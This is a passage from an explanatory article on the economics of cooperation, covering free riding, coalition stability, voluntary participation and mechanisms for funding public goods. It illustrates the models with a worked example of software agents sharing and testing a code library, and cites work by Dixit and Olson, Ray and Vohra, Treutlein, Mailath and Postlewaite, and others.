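A version of this appears in the library example without any leadership, and it shows that the number of members is a poor measure of what an agreement achieves. If each test saved every agent only 0.011 units, a stable coalition among a hundred agents would need 91 members. It would capture 91% of the possible gain, but that gain would be only 10 units, so the coalition would produce 9.1. At b = 0.3, a coalition of four captures just 4% of the possible gain but produces 116 units.

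This may help explain why real treaties often have far more than three members. About 150 countries signed the 1992 climate and biodiversity conventions. FAO asks whether such treaties achieve full cooperation or merely write down what countries would have done anyway. The participation game is a reason to take the second possibility seriously, though it cannot establish that any particular treaty fits that description.

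Differences among the parties do not necessarily help. Suppose some agents use the library heavily and save 0.6 from each test, while others save only 0.1. Two heavy users would form a stable coalition and gain 0.2 each. A light user that joined them would spend 1 and save 0.3, but if it stayed out it would save 0.2 and spend nothing, so it would not join unless someone compensated it. Diamantoudi, Sartzetakis and Strantza (2018), in *International Environmental Agreements*, likewise describe stable agreements that include only one type of country, and show that differences can destabilise an agreement that identical countries would have kept. Grabisch and colleagues cite a 2013 study by Pavlova and de Zeeuw in which differences did produce large coalitions, but only by including countries that contributed little.

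### Voluntary participation and the Coase theorem

All these models restrict what members can agree on, so perhaps freer bargaining would do better. The *Coase theorem*, named after the economist Ronald Coase, holds that parties will reach an efficient outcome if bargaining and enforcement cost nothing. If an outcome wastes something, the parties have a reason to keep negotiating, because they could avoid the waste and share the savings.

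Dixit and Olson (1997), in *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?*, reply that this reasoning omits a decision that comes before bargaining. If participation is truly voluntary, each party must decide whether to come to the negotiation, and only those who come can bargain. In their model of a public good, the results range from extremely inefficient to fully efficient.

A variation on the library example produces both extremes. Instead of running separate tests, the agents can buy a single security audit that costs 1 unit and is worth 0.3 to each of them. Any four can split the cost at 0.25 each and come out ahead. If exactly four join, they buy the audit and the outcome is fully efficient, because nobody needs to buy anything more.

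However, every agent would rather get the audit without paying, and among ten agents there are 210 possible groups of four. If the agents cannot settle who will join, each might decide at random. An agent gains 0.05 by joining if exactly three others join, because the audit would not happen without it. If four or more others join, the agent pays a share of an audit they would have bought anyway. Agents are willing to randomise only if the expected gain from joining equals the expected loss, which requires a low probability of joining. If all use the same probability, the audit goes ahead 19% of the time among five agents, 3% among ten and 1.2% among a hundred, even though it costs 1 unit and is worth a total of 30 to a hundred agents.

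Dixit and Olson also find that even very small transaction costs, such as the time and effort of negotiating, prevent the efficient outcome. The audit's four buyers would each tolerate a cost of up to 0.05, but the margin can be much smaller when many parties must join, as it is for the 334 members of the diluted library. Even the low negotiating costs of software agents could exceed a margin like that. Dixit and Olson outline a form of coercion that would restore efficiency, but it gives up some of the voluntariness that the Coase theorem was supposed to preserve.

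Later work supports the distinction between two parties and many. Paltseva and Ellingsen, in *Confining the Coase Theorem*, study contract negotiations in which everyone is free to contract about behaviour. With two players, all the equilibria they consider are efficient, whether participation is compulsory or voluntary. With more than two players and voluntary participation, in some situations all of these equilibria are inefficient.

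Some parties may still stay out even if the builders can charge for access to the library. *Voluntariness and the Coase Theorem* (Ellingsen and Paltseva, 2011) shows this for *club goods*, which the owners can keep others from using. A party may do better by letting others build the good and then negotiating for access. By then the builders have already spent the money, and letting in another user may cost them little, so the latecomer can hope for a better price. In some of the paper's examples, the only equilibrium is inefficient under a variety of bargaining rules, even without transaction costs.

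### What people do in the laboratory

*Voluntary participation in public goods provision with Coasian bargaining* (Hong and Lim, 2016) tested Dixit and Olson's argument with human subjects. The subjects first chose whether to participate, and those who did then bargained over providing a public good. As predicted, the outcomes were not fully efficient, but voluntary participation reduced efficiency less than the theory implied, particularly with more players.

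One possible reason is that a large group needs its members to be only slightly more willing to join. In the audit example with a hundred agents, each joins with a probability of 0.9%. If that rose to 5%, the audit would go ahead 74% of the time instead of 1.2%. Among ten agents, the same four-percentage-point increase would raise the chance of an audit only from 3% to 7%. So if people join slightly more often than their own interest justifies, the theory could greatly underestimate how often large groups succeed. Agents that calculate their interests more exactly might not make this mistake, even though it helps the group.

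Hong and Lim also let subjects communicate before playing and found little evidence that this helped them coordinate on the efficient outcome. In the audit example, talking does not remove the conflict over who pays, and an agent might use the conversation to announce that it will not join.

*On the Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods* reports another experiment, with results closer to the theory. Few players joined a coalition when its rules required members to take full account of the benefits to one another. This is compatible with Hong and Lim's finding. Dixit and Olson's public good is a single project, which a few participants can provide in full. For a good like the library, where every additional contribution helps, the same few participants would miss most of the possible gain.

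### Opting out of ideal mechanisms

A more ambitious response to free riding is to design rules under which selfish people pay for the right amount of a public good. Such a *mechanism* uses the participants' messages to set the quantity of the good and each participant's bill. A common target is the *Lindahl allocation*, in which each participant pays a personal price per unit that matches what an extra unit is worth to it, and everyone wants the same quantity at those prices. In 1977, Groves and Ledyard designed a mechanism with an efficient equilibrium, and others soon designed mechanisms that reach Lindahl allocations.

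Earlier work on mechanisms for providing public goods assumed that everyone had to take part, as Saijo and Yamato (2008) point out in *Voluntary Participation in the Design of Non-excludable Public Goods Provision Mechanisms*. They let each agent opt out and still benefit from what the others provide, and show that even with only two agents, both may prefer to opt out.

In one example, agent 1 has 3 units of money and agent 2 has 4. Each values its remaining money at face value, and y units of the public good are worth 2 ln y to agent 1 and 3 ln y to agent 2. If both participate, agent 1 pays 2 and agent 2 pays 3, which buys 5 units of the good. Agent 1's payoff is then 1 + 2 ln 5, or about 4.22. If agent 1 opted out, it would keep all its money and still benefit from the 3 units agent 2 pays for, for a payoff of about 5.20. Opting out while agent 1 participates would also raise agent 2's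 payoff, from about 5.83 to 6.08.

Adding identical agents makes participation less attractive. An agent that joins n − 1 others raises the amount of the public good by a factor of n/(n − 1) and gets back ln(n/(n − 1)) times what it contributes. That is 69% of its contribution in a group of two, 11% in a group of ten and 0.1% in a group of a thousand.

With other preferences, everyone in a small group can sometimes be willing to participate. Saijo and Yamato also study agents whose payoff is a weighted average of the logarithms of their private consumption and the public good. By their formula, identical agents that put 80% of the weight on the public good would all participate in a group of three but not in a group of four. Even a weight of 95% sustains full participation only up to six agents. Copying any population with such preferences enough times leaves every agent preferring to opt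 out.

The result changes if an agent expects others to opt out along with it. For identical agents with preferences like those in the numerical example, Saijo and Yamato calculate that an agent in a group of ten participates only if it expects at least six of the other nine to stay out when it does. In a group of a hundred the number is 63, and in a group of a thousand it is 632. As a share of the whole group, the number rises towards about 63%, so in a large group one agent's decision to stay out would have to lead most of the others to do the same.

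An efficient mechanism may perform worse than a simpler one when joining is voluntary. *Comparison of the voluntary contribution and Pareto-efficient mechanisms under voluntary participation* considers identical agents that decide at random whether to join. Once the group is too large for everyone to join, each additional agent lowers the probability that any given agent joins an efficient mechanism. More agents join a simple arrangement in which participants choose their own contributions, so it can provide more of the public good and leave agents better off on average, even though it would be inefficient if everyone had to take part.

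These theories do not fully describe human behaviour. Saijo and Yamato mention that cooperation emerged through spite in experiments they ran with Cason and colleagues, even though their theory predicted none. A person may give up money to keep a free rider from profiting, but an agent that maximises only its own payoff would not.

In *Equilibrium Participation in Public Goods Allocations*, Healy (2010) asks which outcomes would survive if every agent could withhold its payment after the mechanism had chosen an outcome. The public good would then shrink to what the remaining payments could buy. Sometimes dividing the cost differently makes every agent willing to pay. In one example, two agents each owe 20, and agent 1 gets a payoff of 82 by paying and 84 by withholding. If agent 1 instead owes 30 and agent 2 owes 10, both prefer to pay, agent 1 because withholding its larger payment would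 shrink the public good too much.

This remedy works by making the agent most tempted to leave responsible for a larger share of the good, but a group cannot increase every agent's share at once. Healy proves that as the population grows, the set of stable outcomes shrinks towards the one in which nobody contributes. The proof divides a fixed stock of resources among more and more agents, so each agent's influence disappears. If each new agent brings its own resources instead, the result can fail, because an agent that values the good highly enough may be willing to provide some of it alone, however many others there are.

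Healy concludes that large groups need coercion, either through penalties or through a credible threat to produce nothing if anyone withholds payment. One such threat would be to give all the money to an outsider if someone failed to pay. But the outsider would have a reason to bribe one agent not to pay, an objection Healy attributes to Eswaran and Kotwal.

Under Healy's rule, even the library's coalition of four would break up. A member that withheld its unit would save 1 and lose only 0.3, because the other three would keep testing. In the participation game, the other three would stop testing if one member left, so each member stays only to avoid losing the others' tests.

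## How the expected reaction to an exit changes the result

In the participation game, the code library ends up with four testers no matter how many agents depend on it. Under another theory of the same problem, all of the agents can stay in the agreement. The two theories use the same payoffs and differ only in what a party expects the others to do if it leaves.

Suppose all hundred agents have signed, so that each gets 29. An agent that leaves gets 29.7 if the other 99 keep testing, a gain of 0.7. If its exit makes the whole agreement collapse, nobody runs any tests and it gets nothing, a loss of 29. An agent that considers both outcomes possible should stay if it thinks the chance of collapse is above 0.7/29.7, or about 2.4%. This threshold is 26% with ten agents and 0.23% with a thousand, so in a large group even a small perceived chance of collapse can keep everyone in. The pattern reverses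 if the benefit of each test is diluted to 3/N per agent, because the threshold then rises from 26% with ten agents to about a third with a thousand.

### Cores with spillovers

In the simple theory of the core, each group can earn a fixed amount alone. If the group also benefits from what outsiders do, that amount depends on how they respond to its departure, so a definition of the core has to specify their response. Chander and Tulkens did this for cross-border pollution in *The core of an economy with multilateral environmental externalities*. Their *γ-core* (gamma-core) assumes that when a group leaves, the remaining parties stop cooperating and each does what is best for itself. The older *α-core* (alpha-core) assumes that they respond in whatever way hurts the departing group most.

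In the FAO's example of a pollution treaty with ten countries, each country gets 20,000 under full cooperation. By the same formulas, a country that left would get 32,600 if the other nine kept cooperating, 3,800 if they went back to acting individually, and 200 if they stopped cleaning up altogether. The γ-core uses 3,800 and the α-core uses 200, so no single country would leave under either assumption.

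In the library, the α-core and the γ-core are the same because an agent acting alone runs no tests, which is also the worst it can do to the others. A group that left would therefore earn what it would with a separate copy of the code, so no group gains by leaving the full agreement, whatever the value of N.

### Would the others really give up?

Ray and Vohra (2001) object in *Coalitional Power and Public Goods* that the α-core can rest on a very unreasonable forecast. In a public goods problem, the α-core assumes that a departing group expects no one else to contribute, even if the others would benefit from contributing.

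The γ-core avoids this problem because each outsider does what is best for itself. But it does not explain why the outsiders would stop cooperating with each other. If one of the hundred agents left the library agreement, the other 99 would get 28.7 each by continuing to test and nothing by disbanding. The economist Scott Barrett, whose treaty model produced small coalitions, criticised the threat to disband as not credible.

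Chander and Tulkens (2006), in *Cooperation, Stability and Self-Enforcement in International Environmental Agreements*, reply that the threat to disband is rational for parties that look ahead. A country that expects the others to disband will not leave, so the others never have to carry out the threat. If they tolerated its exit instead, they would also have to tolerate the resulting waste. Chander and Tulkens concede that tolerance may be rational when the departing country plays a small role. Their argument is strongest for a country that has a lot of pollution to cut or pays a large part of the cost.

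This concession matters a great deal for large groups of similar agents, because each agent matters less as the group grows. Suppose the 99 remaining agents disband for one round to make the leaver return. Each loses 28.7 and then gains 0.3 a round from the returning agent's tests, so it needs 96 rounds to recover the loss. In a group of ten, the other nine would lose 1.7 each and recover it in six rounds. In a group of four, the remaining three would lose nothing by stopping, since testing would no longer be worthwhile for them. So although a small expected chance of collapse is enough to hold a large group together, its members have less reason to expect one.

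It is also doubtful that the remaining 99 agents would carry on, since each has the same reason to leave as the first one did. Chander and Tulkens similarly ask why, in models with several separate coalitions, coalitions that each seek the best outcome for their own members would not look for a deal that benefits them all.

A grand coalition, which includes every party, may fail to form because some parties refuse to talk. Chander and Tulkens discuss a 2003 paper by Eric Maskin in which this happens. Maskin assumed that any player can at some point break off communication with the others, and he acknowledged that without this assumption the grand coalition would form in his public goods game. Chander and Tulkens suspect that this amounts to assuming the conclusion. The assumption may still suit software agents fairly well, since a program can easily ignore messages if reading an offer would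 weaken its position.

### Following the chain of exits

Grabisch and colleagues model how a treaty forms as a random process in which countries join or leave one at a time. A country moves only if the move immediately raises its payoff, and moves with larger gains are more likely. In their example, pollution harms three of the four countries. If leaving is free, the process always ends with a coalition of two of those three. All four countries sign in only about 1% of cases, and then the unharmed country leaves and one of the others follows.

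An exit cost high enough to stop any country from leaving raises the chance that all four end up in the agreement to only 19%. Most paths still stop at two members, because a third harmed country has no immediate reason to join. So an agreement that would be stable once everyone signed may be unlikely to form.

In the library, the same short-sighted behaviour would shrink a full agreement among a hundred agents to four members. The 96 agents that left would then get 1.2 each, down from 29 under the full agreement.

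A *farsighted* party considers where such a chain ends before it makes the first move. In *A proposal for the reform of the Kyoto Protocol*, Karp and Zhao (2006) use the economist Michael Chwe's definition of farsighted stability. A size is a possible resting point if no chain of moves leads from it to another resting point that everyone who moves along the way would prefer. Every other size has at least one such chain.

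Karp and Zhao find these sizes one at a time, starting with the smallest. The next stable size is the smallest one at which a member gets at least as much as an outsider gets at the previous stable size. For the library, the smallest stable size is four members, and an outsider then gets 1.2. A member would get only 0.5 in a coalition of five, 0.8 in one of six and 1.1 in one of seven, so members would leave until four remained. The next stable size is eight, where each member gets 1.4. A member that left would get only 1.2, because three others would follow it.

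The same reasoning gives stable sizes of 4, 8, 12 and so on, so at most three agents stay out, however large N is. With 99 agents, a coalition of 96 is stable and captures 97% of the possible gain, whereas the myopic coalition of four captures about 4%.

This calculation uses the linear model, where every test is worth the same, and assumes that members run tests only if doing so benefits them jointly. If signing obliged an agent to test regardless, having no members would also be stable, because the fourth agent would rather benefit from the other three agents' tests than sign, and those three would lose money without the fourth. In the diluted version with a hundred agents, the stable sizes are 34 and 68, so at least 32 agents stay out even if everyone is farsighted.

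The table shows what an agent would get by leaving a full agreement under each belief, for three group sizes at which the full agreement is farsightedly stable.

| Number of agents | Payoff if all stay | Leaver's payoff if the others carry on | Leaver's payoff if three more leave | Leaver's payoff if the agreement collapses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2.6 | 3.3 | 2.4 | 0 |
| 100 | 29 | 29.7 | 28.8 | 0 |
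| 1,000 | 299 | 299.7 | 298.8 | 0 |

Farsighted agents have only a weak reason to stay. In a group of a hundred, staying beats leaving by 0.2 on a payoff of 29. An agent would leave if it saw more than a 22% chance that nobody would follow, and the next agent would gain only 0.1 by following. The advantage is 0.2 at every stable size, so it shrinks relative to the payoff as the group grows. Agents that estimate their payoffs with an error of 1% could easily make the wrong decision.

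Foresight also does not help a small coalition grow. Suppose four agents have signed and four more consider joining. If they join one at a time, the last would get 1.4 by signing but 2.1 by staying out, so the coalition never reaches eight. If all four join together, each one's payoff rises from 1.2 to 1.4. Karp and Zhao conclude that agreements can lose members one at a time but cannot gain them that way. In their model, if groups can make binding promises to join together, only the largest of the stable sizes remains stable. They doubt that countries could make such promises before a treaty exists, since any deal at that stage would be informal at best.

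Parties may also try to swap places. With 99 agents, a member of the coalition of 96 might leave, hoping that one of the three outsiders would replace it. An outsider might agree, because it would get 27.8 by joining and 27.6 if the coalition shrank to 92. But the new member could then do the same. Karp and Zhao recognise that such cycles can leave a model without a farsighted solution, and they assume that countries find a way to avoid them.

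### Forming coalitions in sequence

Ray and Vohra try to derive the others' reaction instead of assuming it. In their model, which builds on earlier work by Francis Bloch, parties form coalitions one after another. One party proposes a coalition, which forms if all its members accept. The remaining parties then do the same until everyone belongs to a coalition, which may have only one member. Each coalition is binding and its membership can never change, so its members have to predict what the parties still negotiating will do.

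In the main example, every region gains 1 from each unit of pollution that any region removes, and removing z units costs a region z²/2. Each member of a coalition of s regions removes s units. With four regions, each gets 8 if they all cooperate. If one commits to acting alone, the other three do best by cooperating with each other, and the region acting alone gets 9.5, so full cooperation fails.

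Full cooperation succeeds with five regions. If one region left, the remaining four would split into a loner and a group of three, as they would if they were the only four. Because of that split, the region that left first would get 10.5, less than the 12.5 it gets from full cooperation, so it stays.

Ray and Vohra find that full cooperation also occurs with 8, 13 and 20 regions, but not with any number in between. Continuing their calculation adds 31, 48 and 74 to these numbers. A hundred regions would split into groups of 74, 20, 5 and 1. The lone region would get about 5,900 and each member of the largest group about 3,160, compared with 5,000 each if all hundred cooperated. Together, the four groups would still get 77% of the total payoff from full cooperation.

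More generally, Ray and Vohra prove that a hundred regions form at most seven coalitions and a thousand form at most ten. With these quadratic costs, the total payoff is always more than a third of the maximum. If the outcome were much worse than that, some region could propose full cooperation and the others would accept. This is a much better result than in the participation game, where the pollution treaty's share of the possible gain falls towards zero as the number of countries grows.

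The order of moves also helps parties coordinate. Ray and Vohra point out that their procedure would provide the public good efficiently in Dixit and Olson's model, where agents decide independently whether to join. In the audit example with a hundred agents, the first 96 would commit to staying out, and the last four would buy the audit because nobody else would be left to do it.

These results depend on coalitions being unable to change once they have formed. In the four-region example, the group of three could later offer the loner 14 to cooperate and still keep 6 each, more than the 5.5 each would get without the deal. But they cannot prevent the split by promising the payment in advance, since all four regions would then want to be the loner. Ray and Vohra conclude that full cooperation could come only after an inefficient stage in which one region had committed to acting alone.

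Okada (2022), in *Dynamic bargaining with voluntary participation and externalities*, reaches a more favourable result by allowing renegotiation from the start. Parties choose whether to take part, and those that do can agree on a contract with payments among themselves. If anyone has stayed out, the parties renegotiate the contract, but with some probability the talks end for good. When this probability is small enough, everyone joining at once is an equilibrium. As the probability approaches zero, the agreement approaches the *Nash bargaining solution*, the division that maximises the product of the parties' gains over what they would get without an agreement.

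Okada also shows that in every equilibrium where strategies depend only on the current situation and involve no randomisation, everyone eventually joins unless the talks end first. This takes a finite number of rounds, but a large group might need many, and any round could be the last.

Whether Ray and Vohra's prediction or Okada's is more realistic depends on how easily parties can reverse their commitments. Ray and Vohra give the example of a region that builds factories without pollution controls and would have to tear them down to change course. Agents sharing a code library could probably revise their contracts easily, which would make Okada's prediction more realistic for them. However, an agent that could prove it couldn't renegotiate might gain the loner's advantage.

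### Cooperation without contact

All these theories assume that parties can find out that someone has left. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) studies agents that could never find out, because they live in parts of the universe that cannot affect each other. Each may still care about what happens elsewhere, so they could all benefit by giving some weight to each other's goals. They cannot communicate or enforce a bargain, but if they reason in similar ways, one agent's decision to cooperate is evidence that others will decide the same. Under *evidential decision theory*, an agent counts such evidence when choosing, even though its choice does not cause the others' choices.

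The library example shows roughly how strong the evidence must be. Suppose an agent in a group of a hundred thinks that each of the others is more likely to test if the agent itself tests. By this theory, testing is worthwhile if the difference in probability is more than 2.4 percentage points. The figure is the same as for the fear of collapse because the agent again weighs a loss of 0.7 from testing against a possible loss of 29.7. An agent that counted only the effects of its own choice would ignore the correlation and not test.

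Such agents still have to settle on a compromise, and some of them might prefer a compromise among themselves. Treutlein therefore asks which outcomes are in the core, meaning that no group of agents would do better by leaving. Outsiders can't observe that a group has left, so their reaction is only something the group's members assume in their reasoning. Treutlein compares several such assumptions for cases where each agent's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from all the agents.

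The α-core is the largest of these cores because it assumes the harshest response, but Treutlein doubts that threats should play a role here. He defines a stricter core in which outsiders may form any coalitions and choose any efficient compromise within them, but do not harm others just to punish them. A departing group expects the worst outcome that these rules allow. Treutlein proves that this core is never empty when payoffs add up in the way described.

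The *Nash-equilibrium core* assumes that every outsider pursues its own goals, much as in the γ-core. This core can be empty. In one example, three agents get 5, 5 and 15 when each pursues its own goals. The first two can get 8 each by pursuing a goal they share, but this leaves the third with 5. The third agent insists on at least 15, because it expects the others to act separately if it leaves, and no outcome gives the three agents 8, 8 and 15. The expected collapse of cooperation deters an agent from leaving only if the agent benefits from the others' cooperation, and here the third agent is better off without it.

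Even if the core is not empty, a compromise that looks reasonable may lie outside it. In another of Treutlein's examples, three agents get 3 each without cooperation, and the first two can get 5 each by cooperating with each other. The Nash bargaining solution for all three gives the first two only 4.33 each and the third 5.67, because the first two can help the third much more than it can help them. The first two would do better without the third. The core does contain other outcomes, such as 5, 5 and 3, in which the third agent gains nothing.

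This weakens the case for the Nash bargaining solution as the obvious compromise for agents that cannot negotiate, though Treutlein considers it a plausible candidate. It also differs from Okada's result, in which bargaining among all parties leads towards the Nash solution. The two models make different assumptions, so they do not contradict each other, but comparing them suggests that the result depends on what a smaller group can secure for itself if it stops negotiating with the rest.

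Treutlein leaves open how agents could judge how closely their decisions are correlated. Copies of one model might have better grounds for judging this than strangers in distant parts of the universe. The clash of branch names in Anthropic's experiment suggests a correlation far above 2.4 percentage points for that kind of choice. But those agents had no reason to choose differently from each other, whereas an agent deciding whether to test the library gains 0.7 by leaving the testing to the others.

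## Private valuations and the need for everyone's consent

In the library example, everyone knew what a test was worth to each agent, and an agent could stay out of the agreement and still benefit. An agreement can fail even without this kind of free riding. Suppose a project goes ahead only if every party consents, so nobody can stay out and still benefit. A party may understate what the project is worth to it, hoping to pay less.

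Mailath and Postlewaite (1990), in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, prove that if each party privately knows its own value, the values are independent and all must agree, the probability that the parties approve an efficient project falls to zero as their number grows. Kambhampati (2026), in *Lexicographic Robustness and the Efficiency of Optimal Mechanisms*, describes a similar result by Rob (1989), in *Pollution claim settlements under private information*. In Rob's model, a firm wants to build a polluting plant and must compensate the residents. Each resident can veto the plant, and only that resident knows how much it would harm them.

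The theorem assumes that the parties' values are independent, so a party can't infer anything about the others' values from its own. It also requires everyone's consent, so a party that knows its own value can refuse any deal that it expects to leave it worse off than no project. The parties must cover the cost without outside money, although the theorem holds even if their payments only have to cover it on average. The cost grows in proportion to the number of parties, and some parties may value the project at less than an equal share of the cost. If every party were certain to value the project at more than its share, they would all accept an equal split. Finally, parties report whatever value serves them best, so any rule for sharing the cost has to make it in their interest to report honestly.

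### Why little influence means little money

Suppose the N agents are considering rewriting their library to remove a class of security flaws. A larger group has written more code, so the cost of the rewrite grows with the number of agents and is 0.4N units. The rewrite is worth between 0 and 1 unit to each agent, with every value in that range equally likely, and only that agent knows how much. The average value is 0.5 units per agent and the cost is 0.4 units per agent, so in a large group the rewrite is almost certainly worth doing.

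Charging everyone 0.4 would fail, because about 40% of the agents value the rewrite at less than that and would veto it. The group therefore has to charge high-value agents more, which requires them to admit that their values are high. An agent with a value of 0.9 can instead claim a value of 0 and pay nothing, since an agent with no interest in the rewrite would refuse to pay. The only drawback of lying is that the rewrite becomes less likely. If an honest report raises the chance of approval by 5 percentage points, the agent will pay at most 0.9 × 0.05, or 0.045, on average. In general, if Q(v) is the chance of approval when an agent reports v, an agent with value v pays at most v × (Q(v) − Q(0)) on average.

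That difference in probability is small in a large group, because one report rarely changes the outcome. *Pivotal Players and the Characterization of Influence* (Al-Najjar and Smorodinsky, 1996) shows that the players' influence is greatest under simple majority rule. Even then, if each voter is equally likely to vote either way, a voter decides the outcome about 8% of the time among 101 voters and 0.8% of the time among 10,001. So even under majority rule, influence shrinks like 1/√N. If N agents each pay on the order of 1/√N, they can raise only on the order of √N, while the cost grows like N.

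*Strength in Numbers* (Xi and Xie, 2021) uses a standard formula that gives the exact limit for this example. It replaces each value v with a *virtual value*, v − (1 − F(v))/f(v), where F is the probability that a value is at most v and f is the density. The virtual value is what the group can collect from an agent after leaving it enough to keep agents with higher values honest. For values spread evenly between 0 and 1, it is 2v − 1, which averages zero. The sum of N virtual values is as likely to be negative as positive, and its typical size grows like √N. On average, the agents will together pay at most about 0.23√N.

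| Number of agents | Chance that the rewrite is worth its cost | Most the agents will pay, on average | Cost | Average value needed for approval | Highest possible chance of approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 68% | 0.33 | 0.8 | 0.55 | 41% |
| 10 | 86% | 0.73 | 4 | 0.67 | 3% |
| 100 | 99.97% | 2.3 | 40 | 0.70 | less than 1 in a billion |

The group can cover the cost only if the agents' virtual values average 0.4 when it approves the rewrite, which means their actual values must average 0.7. Two agents often have an average that high, but a hundred almost never do, because their average is nearly always close to 0.5. If the hundred agents instead approved the rewrite whenever it was worth its cost, each agent's report would change the decision about three times in 10,000, and the group would collect less than 0.01 units towards a cost of 40.

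The chance of approval doesn't necessarily fall this fast for every project. According to *The relevance of private information in mechanism design* (Neeman, 2004), it falls like N^(−1/4) in Mailath and Postlewaite's analysis, and Al-Najjar and Smorodinsky later showed that the rate is N^(−1/2).

The result depends heavily on the cost growing with the group. Hellwig's *Public-Good Provision with Many Participants* (2003) shows that if costs and benefits do not depend on the number of participants, large groups come close to providing the efficient amount, as long as that amount is bounded. Ten agents usually cannot fund a rewrite with a fixed price of 4 units, but ten thousand could pay up to 23. Xi and Xie place the boundary at costs that grow like √N. For costs that grow more slowly, they design payment rules under which the group almost always goes ahead and covers the cost. Adding parties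 therefore makes it easier to buy something with a fixed price, but harder to agree on projects whose cost grows with the group.

### Locking out those who do not pay

When agents can be excluded from a good, a high-value agent has more reason to report its value honestly, because it may lose access if it claims a low one. Norman (2002), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Public Goods with Use Exclusions*, finds that for large groups, a very simple rule is close to the best possible among all voluntary arrangements that pay for themselves. The builder sets a fixed fee, goes ahead if the fees cover the cost, and admits whoever pays. No agent can gain by misreporting its value, no agent pays more than the good is worth to it, and the budget always balances.

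However, a fee could not fund the rewrite in the example, which costs 0.4 per agent, even though the average agent values it at 0.5. The fee that raises the most is 0.5, which half of the agents would pay, and it raises only 0.25 per agent. If the rewrite cost 0.2 per agent, a fee of about 0.28 would cover it. About 28% of the agents would then lose access, although letting them in would cost nothing, and the group would forgo 13% of the possible gain. If agents who didn't pay could not be excluded, a hundred agents could raise at most 2.3 of the 20 units needed.

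The fee also has to be final, or agents might hold out for a better price once the rewrite is finished, as in Ellingsen and Paltseva's examples of club goods.

### Checking reports against each other

If values are correlated, the group can use one agent's report to check another's. Neeman gives an example with two agents whose values are either 0 or 1, and each thinks the other has a two-thirds chance of sharing its value. The group can attach a bet to each report. An agent that reports 0 might win 1 unit if the other also reports 0 and lose 2 if the other reports 1. An agent whose value is 0 would break even on average, but one whose value is 1 would lose an average of 1 unit by reporting 0. A similar bet on reports of 1 deters an agent whose value is 0 from reporting 1. Once the agents have revealed their values, the group can charge them almost everything the project is worth to them,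 so it can afford the project whenever the project is efficient.

Neeman argues that this works only because each agent's beliefs about the other reveal its own value. Suppose a third kind of agent has a value of 0 but, like a high-value agent, expects the other agent to have a value of 1. Any bet that is fair to one of these two kinds of agent is fair to the other, so no bet can be used to tell them apart. Neeman proves that if agents with the same beliefs can have different values in this way, the probability of providing the good again falls to zero, even if values are highly correlated.

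The bets can also be impractically large. When correlation is weak, they have to be enormous to have any effect, and most people would refuse them. Pesendorfer (1998), in *Pollution Claim Settlements under Correlated Information*, therefore returns to the polluting plant and rules out any payments from the residents. Each resident suffers damage of either 0 or 1, and damage is correlated because it depends on an unknown common factor, such as how harmful the pollutant is. As the number of residents grows, it becomes possible to build the plant exactly when it is worthwhile, provided that the budget has to balance only on average. (With independent values, balancing on average would not be enough, since Mailath and Postlewaite's theorem already allows it.)

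Pesendorfer's scheme compensates harmed residents only if every resident reports harm. An unharmed resident in a large group thinks this is very unlikely, so it has little reason to lie. Suppose there are a hundred residents, the plant would earn 60 units, and the common factor makes every level of harm equally likely. By Pesendorfer's formula, each resident gets about 18 units if all hundred report harm, which happens about 1% of the time. In that case the plant would do more harm than it earns, so the firm does not build it, but someone must still pay the residents more than 1,800 units in total. When the firm builds the plant, the residents harmed by it receive nothing. They would accept this only if they cared about their average payoff and trusted the payer to stay solvent. Pesendorfer also considers a budget that must balance every time, and finds that large groups still have a positive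 chance of approving the plant.

A designer may not know the parties' beliefs well enough to set up such bets. Kambhampati studies a profit-maximising firm that guards against the worst cases instead of relying on a single estimate of how likely each combination of values is. Suppose a project costs 0.5 per head, and 90 of 100 agents value it at 1 while the other 10 value it at 0. The project is worth 90 units and costs 50, but by Kambhampati's bound, the probability that the firm provides it is at most 1 in 1,024. In a large group, the firm has a substantial chance of providing the project only if nearly everyone values it highly.

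### Agreeing early, or doing without consent

Agents could also commit before they learn their values. Each agent would then expect to gain 0.1 from the rewrite at a price of 0.4, so all would sign. About 40% would later regret signing, so the agreement would have to be binding.

Hellwig (2021), in *Public-Good Provision with Macro Uncertainty about Preferences*, applies this idea to a harder problem, in which a common shock affects everyone's values. In the example, a large group hardly needs its members' reports, because it already knows that their values average about 0.5. If the average depended on how serious the security flaws turned out to be, the group would need those reports to decide well. Hellwig shows that a payment rule can produce the efficient decision and balance the budget every time. The parties would accept the rule before learning their values, but some would refuse it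 afterwards.

The payments in Hellwig's rule depend on the exact probabilities. With more than two parties, no rule that treats them all alike can be efficient, balance the budget and keep everyone honest whatever those probabilities are. But having more parties helps in this respect, because Hellwig finds that the budget imbalance becomes small in large groups.

A simpler solution is to let the majority decide and split the cost equally. An agent would then vote for the rewrite if its value exceeded 0.4. The vote would pass about 97% of the time among a hundred agents, and almost always in larger groups. Among the hundred, the 40 or so agents with values below 0.4 would lose about 8 units in total and the rest would gain about 18, for a net gain of about 10. The winners would gain more than enough to compensate the losers, but any agent could claim compensation by reporting a low value.

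*The Scope of Anonymous Voluntary Bargaining Under Asymmetric Information* (Lehrer and Neeman, 2000) shows that large groups cannot avoid this choice under the conditions it studies. It considers *anonymous* rules, whose outcome depends on how many parties report each value and not on which parties do so. If such a rule gives parties no reason to lie, the outcome in a very large group no longer depends on what its members want. When some members would lose from a change, either the change shrinks to nothing or the group forces it on some of them. The result allows values to be correlated among "neighbours", as long as they are almost independent across the group as a whole.

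Lehrer and Neeman suggest that this helps explain why reforms of property rights can take so long. Owners of land above a shared oil field usually do better if they run the field as a single unit. They cite a study by Libecap and Wiggins, which found that as late as 1975, as many as 60% of oil fields in Oklahoma and 80% in Texas were not fully unified, although people generally agreed that unification was efficient. Libecap's case studies of such reforms indicate that both the number of owners and uncertainty about their gains affected how quickly they agreed. Two-owner fields would presumably have been easier to unify, but case studies cannot separate the effect of private information from that of ordinary bargaining costs.

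### What an organisation can add

Battaglini and Palfrey (2024), in *Organizing for Collective Action*, ask how much an organisation can achieve if it can neither force nor pay anyone to act. In their model, a group succeeds if at least m of its n members do some work. Every member then receives the same known benefit, but each member alone knows how burdensome its own work would be.

A *volunteer-based organisation* first asks members whether they are willing to work. If fewer than m, the number the project needs, say yes, it asks nobody to work, so no effort is wasted. If more than m say yes, it picks m of them at random. Each person picked has a reason to follow through, because they know that the project will fail without them. Members of a large group are otherwise rarely pivotal in this way.

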